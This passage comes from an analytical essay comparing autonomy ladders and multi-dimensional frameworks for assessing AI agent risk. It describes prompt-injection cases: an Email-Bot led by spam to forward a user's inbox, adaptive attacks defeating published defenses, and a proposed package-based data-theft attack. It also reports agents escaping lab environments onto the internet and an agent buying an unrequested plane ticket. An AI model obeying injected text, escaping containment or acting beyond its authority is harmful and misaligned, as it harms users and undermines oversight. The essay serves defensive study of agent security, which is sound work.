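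Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Vendors have usually restricted the outgoing channel, which is difficult because even loading an image can carry stolen data in the image's web address. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests. An injected instruction can still make an answer wrong in that mode, but it has fewer ways to send data out.

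The trifecta covers only stolen data, and an attacker who redirects a payment doesn't need to learn any secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers more kinds of harm. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
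- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (alter data or settings, for example) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, by a person or some other reliable check. In Meta's main example, a spam message tells a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because Email-Bot has all three properties, and removing any one of them stops it. Without A, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders, so it never sees the spam. Without B, it runs in something like a test environment, with nothing worth stealing. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

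Neither Willison nor Meta considers who picks the next step. When Meta writes that an agent with all three properties shouldn't "operate autonomously", it means without supervision. The invoice pipeline has all three properties, since it reads strangers' emails, has access to the company's bank account and moves money. The coding agent reads untrusted input if customers write the bug reports, and it has access to sensitive data because Meta counts source code as sensitive. But it has little ability to change state or communicate externally, as it has no network connection and can change only a copy that the developer can delete. Under the Rule of Two, the pipeline is therefore in the danger zone and the coding agent is outside it, which reverses their order on the ladder.

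Willison liked the rule but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He argued in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm together, even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B may change state only where doing so doesn't affect the user's security, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

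Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends heavily on what a developer considers sensitive. Suppose an agent reads news sites and posts summaries to a company's public social media account. It handles no secrets, so a developer might decide that it lacks property B. An attacker could still make it publish a false announcement about the company. On Ayzenberg's reading, the account is a sensitive system and the agent has all three properties, but the rule only helps if the developer recognizes this.

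### If models learn to resist injection

Both rules are based on the assumption that a determined attacker can get a model to follow hidden instructions, and in 2025 there was good reason to assume so. Willison describes work by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the 12 were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks.

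Newer results are more encouraging. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions in place of the user. Willison, who reported the result in August 2026, wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested an attack that might still work because each step looks like ordinary development work. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals data.

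If resistance like this holds up against attackers who adapt, untrusted input will become a weaker predictor of harm. But when something does go wrong, what the tools can do would matter as much as before.

### Harm without an attacker

Neither rule covers harm that occurs without an attacker. Meta states that satisfying the Rule of Two doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. In another of Meta's hypothetical examples, a "high-velocity internal coder" writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure, can change production systems and works with as little human intervention as possible. It satisfies the Rule of Two because filters keep untrusted data away from it, but it could still misunderstand a request and delete the wrong database.

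The rules also don't cover an agent that pursues a wrong aim of its own. Keeping out untrusted text doesn't correct a goal that came from training or from a badly worded request by the agent's user. NVIDIA mentions agents that found an unexpected way out of lab environments and onto the internet in the summer of 2026. They were running with reduced safeguards on long tasks, and NVIDIA attributes the danger to the same abilities that let agents solve problems creatively.

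Security researchers attribute an agent's risk to its tools and to untrusted input. Whether outsiders can write the input has little effect on whether a model makes a mistake, but restricting the agent's permissions limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks. An agent without a payment tool, for example, can't pay the wrong person. Microsoft advises developers to assume that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection could do anything the agent can do for its user.

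Labels can also prevent some innocent mistakes if they record who may read each piece of data. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, only people who could read both may see its reply ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the software won't let the agent send it to Marco without asking Alex first. The trifecta and the Rule of Two weren't meant for cases like this, where nobody is attacking.

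### The rung as a multiplier

NVIDIA concedes that autonomy makes the risk from tools harder to limit. Limiting that risk depends largely on keeping an attacker's data away from the tools, and NVIDIA writes that this becomes "significantly more difficult with each increase in autonomy level". At level 1, a developer can often reorder the steps. At level 2, they can list the flows and deal with the dangerous ones. A level 3 system usually can't be usefully rearranged, so the developer has to clean untrusted data as it arrives, trace it during the run or, as a last resort, require a person's approval for every sensitive tool. NVIDIA also describes levels 1 and 2 as slightly riskier than level 0, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of its statement that higher levels aren't inherently riskier. Lynch and Harang likewise tell developers that the remaining risk lies mostly in tools,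 but also advise them to "minimize autonomy wherever possible".

A loop lets an agent keep trying after an error, which makes it useful but can also help an attacker. Lynch and Harang show an agent trying to install a malicious package from an address the attacker had mistyped. When the installation failed, the agent corrected the spelling and tried again. A fixed pipeline would probably have stopped at the error.

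On this view, the rung multiplies the risk from tools but doesn't create it. As a rough model, the expected loss from an attack is the damage the tools can do times the chance that the attack reaches them. In an invented example, an attacker could steal $10,000 through a payment tool, and one attack in a hundred succeeds against a carefully ordered pipeline, but five in a hundred succeed against a loop. Moving from the pipeline to the loop raises the expected loss per attack from $100 to $500. If the company caps payments at $100, the expected loss rises only from $1 to $5, and if there is no payment tool, it is zero in both designs.

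The multiplier is also limited, because the chance can't exceed 100%. The invoice pipeline is already close to that limit, since every email that looks like an invoice leads straight to a payment. Rebuilding the pipeline as an agent that chooses its own steps, with the same inbox and bank access, could add very little to the chance that a stranger's text reaches the payment tool.

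## The case for describing agents on several dimensions

To estimate risk by multiplying the damage a tool can do by the chance that an attack reaches it, you need two numbers, and a ladder gives only one. AI governance researchers, who study the rules and institutions for controlling AI, often want more than two. They describe an agent by a profile, a set of separate grades for properties such as how much it does unsupervised, what it can affect and how complex its goals are. On this view, judging the risk requires knowing both the model's freedom and its reach.

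### Robotics had the same argument earlier

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a working group to agree on a measure of autonomy for drones, driverless vehicles and other unmanned machines. The group first called its central concept "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability". Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, illustrate the reason with a washing machine. It needs no help during a wash cycle, but that alone doesn't make it highly autonomous.

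ALFUS therefore gives a machine three scores:

- **Mission complexity**, which rises with tight deadlines, demands for precision and the need to work with others.
- **Environmental complexity**, which rises with difficult terrain, poor visibility or radio interference.
- **Human independence**, which rises with the share of the mission that the machine plans and carries out itself.

Each score is a weighted average of more specific measurements. Averaging the three scores would give a single index, but Huang and colleagues thought it would probably be too simple to convey what a machine can do. The washing machine would score high on human independence and low on the other two.

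A higher ALFUS score doesn't mean more risk. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the machine has, so a more independent robot could be the safer choice for a hard mission. They present this as a postulate and give no accident data. The size of the gap depends heavily on how someone describes the mission. The invoice pipeline has almost no gap if its mission is to pay the bills that arrive, but a large one if it must pay only the genuine ones.

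The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) goes further and recommends that the US Department of Defense "abandon the use of" levels of autonomy. The board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, objected that a machine can be at several levels at once. A drone might steer itself between points on a map while a person decides where to aim its camera, and this division of work can change during the flight. The board also thought that levels led designers to focus on the computer rather than on how it works with its operators.

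Instead of using levels, the board proposed that designers ask which decisions at each rank of command go to people and which to computers, how that division changes during a mission, and what the military gives up in return for more autonomy. One possible trade-off is that software that performs best in expected situations may perform badly in unexpected ones.

This advice is weaker evidence about risk than it may sound, because the board didn't test whether levels predict accidents. It wanted better designs and believed that the military was using too little autonomy, partly because talk of levels encouraged fears of uncontrolled machines. But its point that a system can be at several levels at once applies to AI agents. For example, a coding agent that edits files freely but asks before going online has no single level of human oversight.

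### Four dimensions of agency

Similar proposals for language-model agents followed. In the 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and other AI systems, and instead described degrees of "agenticness". They gave it four components: how complex the system's goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work without human help or supervision.

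Tools appear in this scheme only as one source of environmental complexity. Yet in one of the paper's examples, the harm comes from the agent's authority to spend money. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. Shavit and colleagues point out that the deployer could have required approval and that the user could have withheld the authority to buy things. Neither spending authority nor the possibility of a refund is among the scheme's four components.

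Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a more detailed scheme. They compared seven definitions of AI agents and drew out four dimensions, each with grades from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity concerns how hard the agent's goals are to reach, and generality concerns how many kinds of task it can do. Efficacy has its own method of grading. The others work as follows, where the "principal" is usually the person or group the agent acts for:

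| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task automatically, while the principal directly oversees the others | One goal, by a fairly direct route | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal, by a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
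| 3 | Does most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several domains that need different mental skills |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

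The autonomy grades are adapted from a scale for self-driving cars, so they mostly describe how much a person has to be involved. They don't distinguish a model that chooses its own steps from code that runs unattended. As a result, the invoice pipeline's code could count as tight external control or, since no person intervenes, as no control at all.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the dimensions separately because each one matters for a different decision. Autonomy helps determine how closely people should monitor an agent, and efficacy helps determine how much harm it could do. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people want. A tester can compare a summarizing agent's output with summaries that people wrote, but has no such reference for a long plan that trades off several values. Generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough, since a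 general agent can carry problems between sectors.

The dimensions also interact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's efficacy is wholly contained, its behavior is robustly aligned with what people want, and its capabilities are significantly limited. Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face oppose fully autonomous agents without listing such exceptions, but their definition already excludes agents that work within fixed constraints. The two positions may therefore differ mainly over whether containment is part of the definition of autonomy or a separate dimension.

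*Nature* published a later version of the paper in August 2026. According to the abstract on The Living Library, a website that collects research on governance, that version keeps the same four dimensions but puts more emphasis on the profiles as practical guidance. The grades here come from the 2025 version.

### How the efficacy grade works

To grade efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine an agent's power within its environment with the kind of environment it is in. An agent with constrained power has few actions or only weak ones, and its effects are usually local and temporary. Intermediate power brings substantial, lasting change, and comprehensive power approaches full control. The environments are:

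- **Simulated:** a space with controlled boundaries, which people can often reset.
- **Mediated:** the outside world, but only by way of people who interpret the agent's output and act on it.
- **Physical:** a space with tangible objects that the agent affects directly, where changes last and may be irreversible.

| Environment | Observation only | Constrained power | Intermediate power | Comprehensive power |
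|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The grade is the sum of a power score, from 0 for observation to 3 for comprehensive, and an environment score, from 0 for simulated to 2 for physical. The exception is an agent that can only observe, which always gets a grade of 0. Comprehensive power in a simulation (3 + 0) gets the same grade, E.3, as constrained power in the physical world (1 + 2).

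The reasoning is that a consequential environment amplifies even small powers, while containment limits large ones. That seems broadly right, but the relative weights of power and environment are arbitrary. Consider a program that can rewrite everything in a game world and a robot that can only open and close one valve in a chemical plant. Both get E.3, although a reset would undo anything the program did and a wrongly opened valve could injure people. One reason to grade the program above zero is that a capable agent might escape from its simulation, a worry that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge. They call the grades heuristics, accept that the weights may need adjusting, and suggest adding measures such as speed, scale and reversibility.

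They also suggest replacing judgment with a measure called empowerment, which captures how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. On their version, which runs from 0 to 1, an agent below about one third would have constrained power and one above two thirds would have comprehensive power. This could work for a robot in a room, which sees the result when it moves a chair. It would work badly for the invoice pipeline, which could empty the company's account and still score close to zero because its payments barely affect the emails it reads next.

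### Four example profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and Waymo's self-driving car. Newer models have since replaced the two language models.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
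| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude are the best example of why agents should be described on more than one dimension, because they have the same autonomy grade but differ in what their actions affect. AlphaGo chooses its moves without supervision, but people start and end the games, and its moves affect nothing outside them. Claude can also carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, but some of those actions affect real software.

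ChatGPT-3.5 gets a higher efficacy grade than AlphaGo because its answers can influence what people think and do, even though it can't act online itself. Waymo's car has the highest efficacy of the four because it moves through traffic and its actions can rarely be undone. But it can only drive, so it is less general than either language model.

The profiles don't always show which system needs more caution. One system clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Claude ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs have no clear order. For instance, Waymo exceeds Claude in autonomy and efficacy but not in generality. To rank those pairs, someone must decide how much each dimension counts, as in schemes that produce a single risk tier.

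A profile also describes one version of a system in one setting. The same model gets a different profile when developers connect it to tools. Releasing an agent to hundreds of millions of users can sharply increase its efficacy, even if the model doesn't change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise both autonomy and goal complexity. They leave open how much an agent must change before it needs a new profile, but favor reassessing each deployment regularly.

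### Where a bank transfer fits

The invoice pipeline is hard to classify under this scheme. It pursues one goal directly (GC.1) and does one specific task (G.1). Its autonomy could be rated A.1 because it automates a single task. But that task is all it does, and it works without oversight, which is close to the wording of A.5.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to favor the lower grade. They write that agents that only execute predefined workflows "may require minimal oversight", and that periodic review may be enough for an A.1 agent because its actions are predictable and tightly constrained. But an agent that follows predictable steps can still pay an unexpected recipient, and a monthly review could find a fraudulent payment only after the money had gone.

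The paper's account of efficacy, by contrast, calls for stronger safeguards where an agent can do more damage. The two pieces of advice are compatible if "minimal oversight" applies only to workflows with little power, but the paper doesn't state that condition, and it also says that oversight should match an agent's independence. Under the autonomy advice, the pipeline would run with almost no oversight, while the efficacy advice might require approval for every payment.

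How far efficacy justifies requiring approval for a bank transfer depends on whether the transfer's environment counts as simulated, mediated or physical. It isn't simulated, because the money is real, and it isn't mediated, because no person interprets the model's output before the payment. It isn't literally physical either, because a transfer involves no tangible object. But it shares the features that make physical environments dangerous, because nobody stands between the agent and the effect, and the effect may be permanent.

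Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss two related cases. They contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, but don't assign either to an environment. They also say that Claude with tools works mainly in a mediated environment but can act more directly through calls to other software. The pipeline's power is debatable too. Its single kind of action suggests constrained power, but its lasting and potentially large effects suggest intermediate power. Its grade could therefore be anything from E.2, the same as a chatbot, to E.4, the same as a driverless car.

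The most natural grade for the pipeline may be E.3, which means constrained power in a physical environment. The coding agent can also get E.3, because its isolated machine resembles a simulated environment and the agent can change everything inside it. The coding agent would get higher grades than the pipeline for goal complexity and generality, and for autonomy if the pipeline is at A.1. With these grades, it ranks at or above the pipeline on every dimension, so their profiles give the same order as the ladder.

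This is a problem with the grades, not with using several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could define the third environment by direct and lasting effects instead of by tangible objects, which would settle where the bank transfer belongs. They could also give less weight to power over things that people can restore. With both changes, the pipeline would probably get a higher efficacy grade than the coding agent.

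Efficacy and autonomy also overlap. Suppose the company asked a clerk to check each invoice and enter the payment by hand. This would lower efficacy, because the environment would be mediated, and it might also lower autonomy, because a person would control the outcome. Adding the two grades would then count one safeguard twice. The ALFUS group reported overlaps among its three scores.

### Five roles for the user

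Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, return to a ladder but limit what it ranks. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. To explain the levels, they imagine five versions of one agent with the same model, tools, computer and request, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy:

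1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work. The agent helps on demand, for example by summarizing a report or suggesting search terms.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks. The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent takes the lead and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can request changes but may not be able to take control.
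4. **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it needs something it can't supply, such as a password, or when it wants approval for a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The agent decides everything. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Holding the model and tools constant shows that developers can choose how much to involve the user. Even a highly capable agent can ask before every step. But the levels don't isolate control flow, because as the agent takes over planning, the user also loses chances to step in. The five versions are also thought experiments, so they can't show how much harm each level causes.

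Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs constantly in the background, unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but often asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) also separates autonomy from tools, attributing an agent's autonomy to how people configure it. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "action space" for the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach, and "autonomy" for how rarely it stops for approval.

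The invoice pipeline fits the observer level on one reading, because people can only watch it or switch it off. The coding agent fits the approver level, because a developer decides whether to accept its work. Ranking the two by the user's role therefore reverses their order under control flow. The pipeline doesn't fit its level perfectly, because Feng and colleagues expect an observer-level agent to plan over long periods, which the pipeline never does. The level also doesn't reflect the danger of moving money, since the unsupervised calculator could be at the same level as the pipeline and differ from it only in its tools.

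Feng and colleagues think the risk of observer-level agents, the top level, depends on the environment. Careful development of these agents may be justified, they say, in a closed environment that keeps the consequences away from the outside world. They also describe two agents that could make money for themselves, an ability that some AI companies' safety policies treat as a warning sign. One succeeds alone, while the other succeeds once a user clicks "approve". The second would look safer in a test of what agents can do alone, but the risks are similar if all it needs is a simple approval.

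"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes an "autonomy certificate" as its main policy. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed. Adding a tool that can alter a database, for instance, would require a new review even if the user's role stayed the same. The certificate therefore takes account of both the agent's autonomy and its technical setup and environment, but it grades only autonomy.

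Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then increasing the user's involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. This partly undermines their separation of autonomy from capability, because a weak agent that developers have set to run unattended will fail without help and so get a low level, even though nobody supervises it in use. Cihon and colleagues have proposed inspecting an agent's code instead. Feng and colleagues consider this a useful preliminary check, but one that can't fully show how users and agents interact.

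### Which dimensions, and on what evidence?

Researchers who reject a single scale don't agree on what should replace it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes rating agents on preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, all measured from patterns of activity inside the model. None of these dimensions covers the tools an agent can use, so two copies of a model could get the same ratings even if only one has access to a bank account.

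*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* ranks agents on one dimension, their architecture, on the grounds that nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will hold a capable agent back. The paper still distinguishes architecture from permissions and behavior, and accepts that the three often diverge. For example, an agent may be able to rewrite its own configuration but have permission only for routine tasks. Ranking by architecture alone is reasonable when planning for the worst case, but it is less useful for comparing ordinary deployments, which may have the same architecture and different permissions.

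*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers of agentic products, offers some evidence that different dimensions bring different risks. It uses nearly the same four characteristics as Shavit and colleagues. Eight of the 35 participants raised the risk of agents breaking the rules they were supposed to follow, which participants linked to autonomy. Participants linked complex environments to attacks on the agent's resources. Nineteen mentioned inaccuracy, and they thought complex goals made it worse because errors accumulate over many turns. These are developers' perceptions, not counts of incidents, but they fit the view that a single number would combine problems that need different remedies.

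Even on a single scale, moving up a level can change the type of harm without necessarily increasing it. Lassiter and Bent associate the lowest autonomous level with people relying too much on a system, and the next with targeted manipulation, for example through recommendations and advertising.

There is little evidence that any set of dimensions predicts harm. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, searched for research on governing agentic AI published between 2020 and 2025. Of more than 3,000 results, 21 peer-reviewed papers met their criteria. They labeled only one as empirical and most of the others as conceptual or legal. Their search left out work without formal peer review, which is a large share of AI research, so it probably understates how much evidence exists. But neither Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nor Feng and colleagues test their grades against recorded harm.

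### What the frameworks leave out

The table compares the frameworks by whether they cover four facts about an agent: who controls its steps, what its tools may do, whether people can undo its effects, and whether outsiders can write its input. "Partly" means that a framework includes the fact but doesn't grade it separately. "Empty" means that none of the framework's dimensions include the fact, even if the surrounding text mentions it.

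| Framework | Control flow | Tool permissions | Reversibility | Untrusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFUS (Huang and colleagues) | Partly: share of the mission the machine plans | Partly: rules of engagement and authority over data affect mission complexity | Empty | Empty |
| Defense Science Board | Partly: division of decisions between people and computers | Partly: bounds on delegated actions | Empty | Empty |
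| Shavit and colleagues | Partly: adaptability and independent execution | Partly: use of several tools makes an environment more complex | Empty | Empty |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Partly: autonomy, combined with oversight | Partly: efficacy reflects the range and power of actions | Partly: helps define the environments | Empty |
| Feng and colleagues | Partly: whether the user or the agent plans | Partly: belongs to agency, which has no grades | Empty | Empty |

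None of the five frameworks fully covers control flow, because they mainly divide work between people and machines. A ladder such as Anthropic's divides work between prewritten code and a model. When code runs a model unattended, as in the invoice pipeline, the five frameworks have no consistent way to show whether the code or the model is choosing the steps.

ALFUS, the Defense Science Board, Shavit and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues do not include reversibility as a dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it to distinguish environments, but their framework would give the same grade to a payment that the bank can recall and one that it can't.

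None of the five covers untrusted input. ALFUS counts adversaries toward mission complexity, and the Defense Science Board warns about jamming and cyberattacks, but neither addresses whether an adversary can write what the machine reads. Suppose the company closed its public inbox and accepted invoices only through a portal for suppliers it had already checked. Strangers could no longer send the pipeline instructions or fake bills, but the pipeline's grades for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality would stay the same.

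## Can autonomy be scored from code and documentation?

Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, one careful reader could grade the invoice pipeline's efficacy E.2 and another E.4. Any ladder or profile has this problem if its levels leave room for interpretation. When people score the same system differently, nobody can properly test whether the scores predict harm, and a company can choose an assessor who will give it the score it wants. Researchers have tried to make scoring more consistent by basing it on things anyone can look up, such as settings in source code or statements in the developer's documentation.

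### A pilot with ten applications

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, scored agents by reading their orchestration code without running them. This is inexpensive, and a dangerous agent can't do any damage during the assessment. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework in which many of a developer's choices appear as named settings. Five were the most popular projects that depend on AutoGen, and the other five were projects the researchers considered significant.

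Three researchers rated each application on five attributes. Actions and environment describe the impact a system can have, while orchestration, human in the loop and observability describe oversight. Each attribute has three levels, and the level depends on particular settings in the code. Docker, which appears in the table, runs programs in containers.

| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy |
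|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only: `code_execution_config=False` | Ready-made tools: also `False`, but a system message includes "execute the function" | Any code: not set to `False` |
| Environment | Limited access: `use_docker=True`, no `browser_config` | Protected: `use_docker=True`, with `browser_config` | Internet and local machine: `use_docker=False` |
| Orchestration | Fixed in advance: turn limit of 1 or less, or never called | Flexible but finite: turn limit above 1 | Unbounded: no turn limit |
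| Human in the loop | Asks after every step: `human_input_mode=ALWAYS` | Asks when to stop: `TERMINATE`, or a mixture of modes | Never asks: `NEVER` |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users: code sets up a display | Logs: code calls caching, logging or tracing | No logs: no such code |

Some of these settings only roughly reflect the attribute being scored. For orchestration, the raters looked at the turn limit, which isn't quite the same as who picks the next step. Anthropic's evaluator-optimizer pattern would count as flexible with a limit of ten rounds, even though it follows a single path. For environment, a container with no browser settings counts as limited access, although AutoGen's containers can reach the internet by default. For actions, all ready-made tools get the same middle score, so a tool that pays invoices would score the same as one that searches the web.

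### How far the raters agreed

Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which shows how much more often several raters agree than they would by chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 overall, but it varied a lot between attributes:

- Orchestration: 0.67
- Human in the loop: 0.65
- Environment: 0.60
- Observability: 0.47
- Actions: 0.30

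By this measure, the raters were most consistent about the attribute closest to what ladders rank, and least consistent about what the system can do. A regulator who wants scores that hold up in a dispute might therefore prefer a ladder, because control flow is easier to read from code. But if security researchers are right that risk lies mainly in tools, a ladder would consistently measure the wrong attribute, and the one that matters most would be the hardest to score.

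The raters had trouble scoring actions because developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks, and AutoGen's settings don't show what those tools do. Environment was similarly hard to score because an application in a container may still reach other systems through their APIs. For observability, the raters struggled to separate debugging logs from information that helps a user follow what the agent is doing.

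The gap between 0.67 and 0.30 may exaggerate the difference in how often the raters agreed, though, because kappa also depends on how varied the scores are. The formula is κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that match and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If the three raters were unanimous on seven applications and split two to one on the other three, for both attributes, then 24 of the 30 pairs would match and *P* would be 0.80. The final orchestration scores are spread over three levels, which puts *P*ₑ at about 0.40 and kappa at about 0.67. Almost every application scored high on actions, so *P*ₑ could be about 0.71, which would make kappa about 0.3. These splits are invented, but they reproduce both published results, so the raters may have disagreed about equally often on the two attributes. Even so, a kappa of 0.30 means the raters weren't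 good at picking out the few applications with less power to act.

### The ten applications compared

The raters scored each application independently, then agreed on a consensus score. "High" always means more autonomy, so a high score for "human in the loop" means that the agent never consults anyone.

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
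| AutoGen Studio | High | High | Middle | High | Middle |
| Composio | High | High | Low | High | Low |
| Sibyl System | High | High | Middle | High | Middle |
| Dream Team | High | Middle | Middle | High | Low |
| GraphRAG_Ollama | Middle | Low | Low | Low | Middle |
| AutoTx | Middle | Middle | Middle | High | Middle |
| Letta | High | High | High | High | Low |
| h2oGPT | High | High | Middle | Middle | Low |
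| Langflow | High | High | High | High | Low |
| GPT-Academic | High | High | High | Low | Middle |

Composio, a platform for building agents, runs its agents in a fixed order, so it would rank near the bottom of an autonomy scale. But those agents can run any code, outside a container and without consulting anyone. AutoGen, which the agents use, runs code inside Docker by default, but Composio's developers consistently override this.

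GPT-Academic, an assistant for reading and writing research papers, would be near the top of a ladder because nothing limits how long its agents can keep going. It has the same high scores as Composio for actions and environment, but it always consults the user. If an agent is about to delete the wrong files, GPT-Academic's user has a chance to stop it, while Composio's user may learn about it only afterwards. For that kind of harm, the ladder probably has the two in the wrong order. Consulting the user isn't a complete safeguard, because an AutoGen agent set to ask after every step may carry on after a delay if its developer has also set up an automatic reply.

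These two applications show that control flow, power to act and human oversight don't always go together in real software, but a sample of ten is too small to show how often they diverge. All three applications with high orchestration also scored high on both actions and environment, but so did four of the other seven. Action scores vary too little across the sample to tell whether developers usually give their freest agents the most power. Cihon and colleagues also did not record harms, so we can't tell from the scores which applications are more dangerous in practice.

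Some of the consensus scores are also debatable. Cihon and colleagues write that Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that involves a person and others that don't. Under their scheme, such a mixture should get a middle score for human in the loop, but Dream Team received a high score and GraphRAG a low one. They also write that no system received a low score for observability, although their results list five. They most likely meant "high", since every application kept at least some logs.

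### What the settings can't show

A score based on code describes an application before anyone has deployed it. A mail tool that is harmless with a test account can be dangerous with the chief executive's, but the code may be identical because the account details are added only at deployment. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents called skills, recommends separating the capabilities a skill's author claims from the permissions the software enforces at runtime. In one of its demonstrations, an agent was allowed to read old conversations and send Slack messages. An instruction hidden in a GitHub issue could make the agent use those permissions to send information to a recipient the user had never approved.

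Platforms such as AutoGen Studio and Composio are also hard to score because their users can build agents with different degrees of autonomy. One score for the platform may not fit any particular agent built on it. Human oversight is difficult to reduce to one setting because an application can consult its user through one agent while many sub-agents work without asking anyone. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

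### When the model writes the orchestration

Autonomy can be scored from orchestration code only if that code exists before the run. AutoGen's AutoBuild extension already broke this condition in 2023, because it can create sub-agents without limit to complete a task. Claude Code's dynamic workflows go further, because the model writes a new orchestration program for each task. Anthropic suggests using them for tasks like searching a whole codebase for bugs or converting 500 files to a new format.

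A reviewer who inspected Claude Code's source code beforehand could learn that the model can write a dynamic workflow, but not what that program would contain. Reading the finished program, the reviewer might see a fixed sequence with a set number of subagents and give it a low score for orchestration. On its first run, though, the workflow belongs at the top of a scale of control-flow autonomy, because the model chose the sequence itself. It would also get the highest rating in Hugging Face's smolagents table.

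However, the system can drop to a lower rung later if users keep the program and run it again. The file is the same, but the model wrote it before the second run began, so its sequence is fixed in advance. The system becomes a fixed sequence with agents inside it, because the subagents still choose their own steps.

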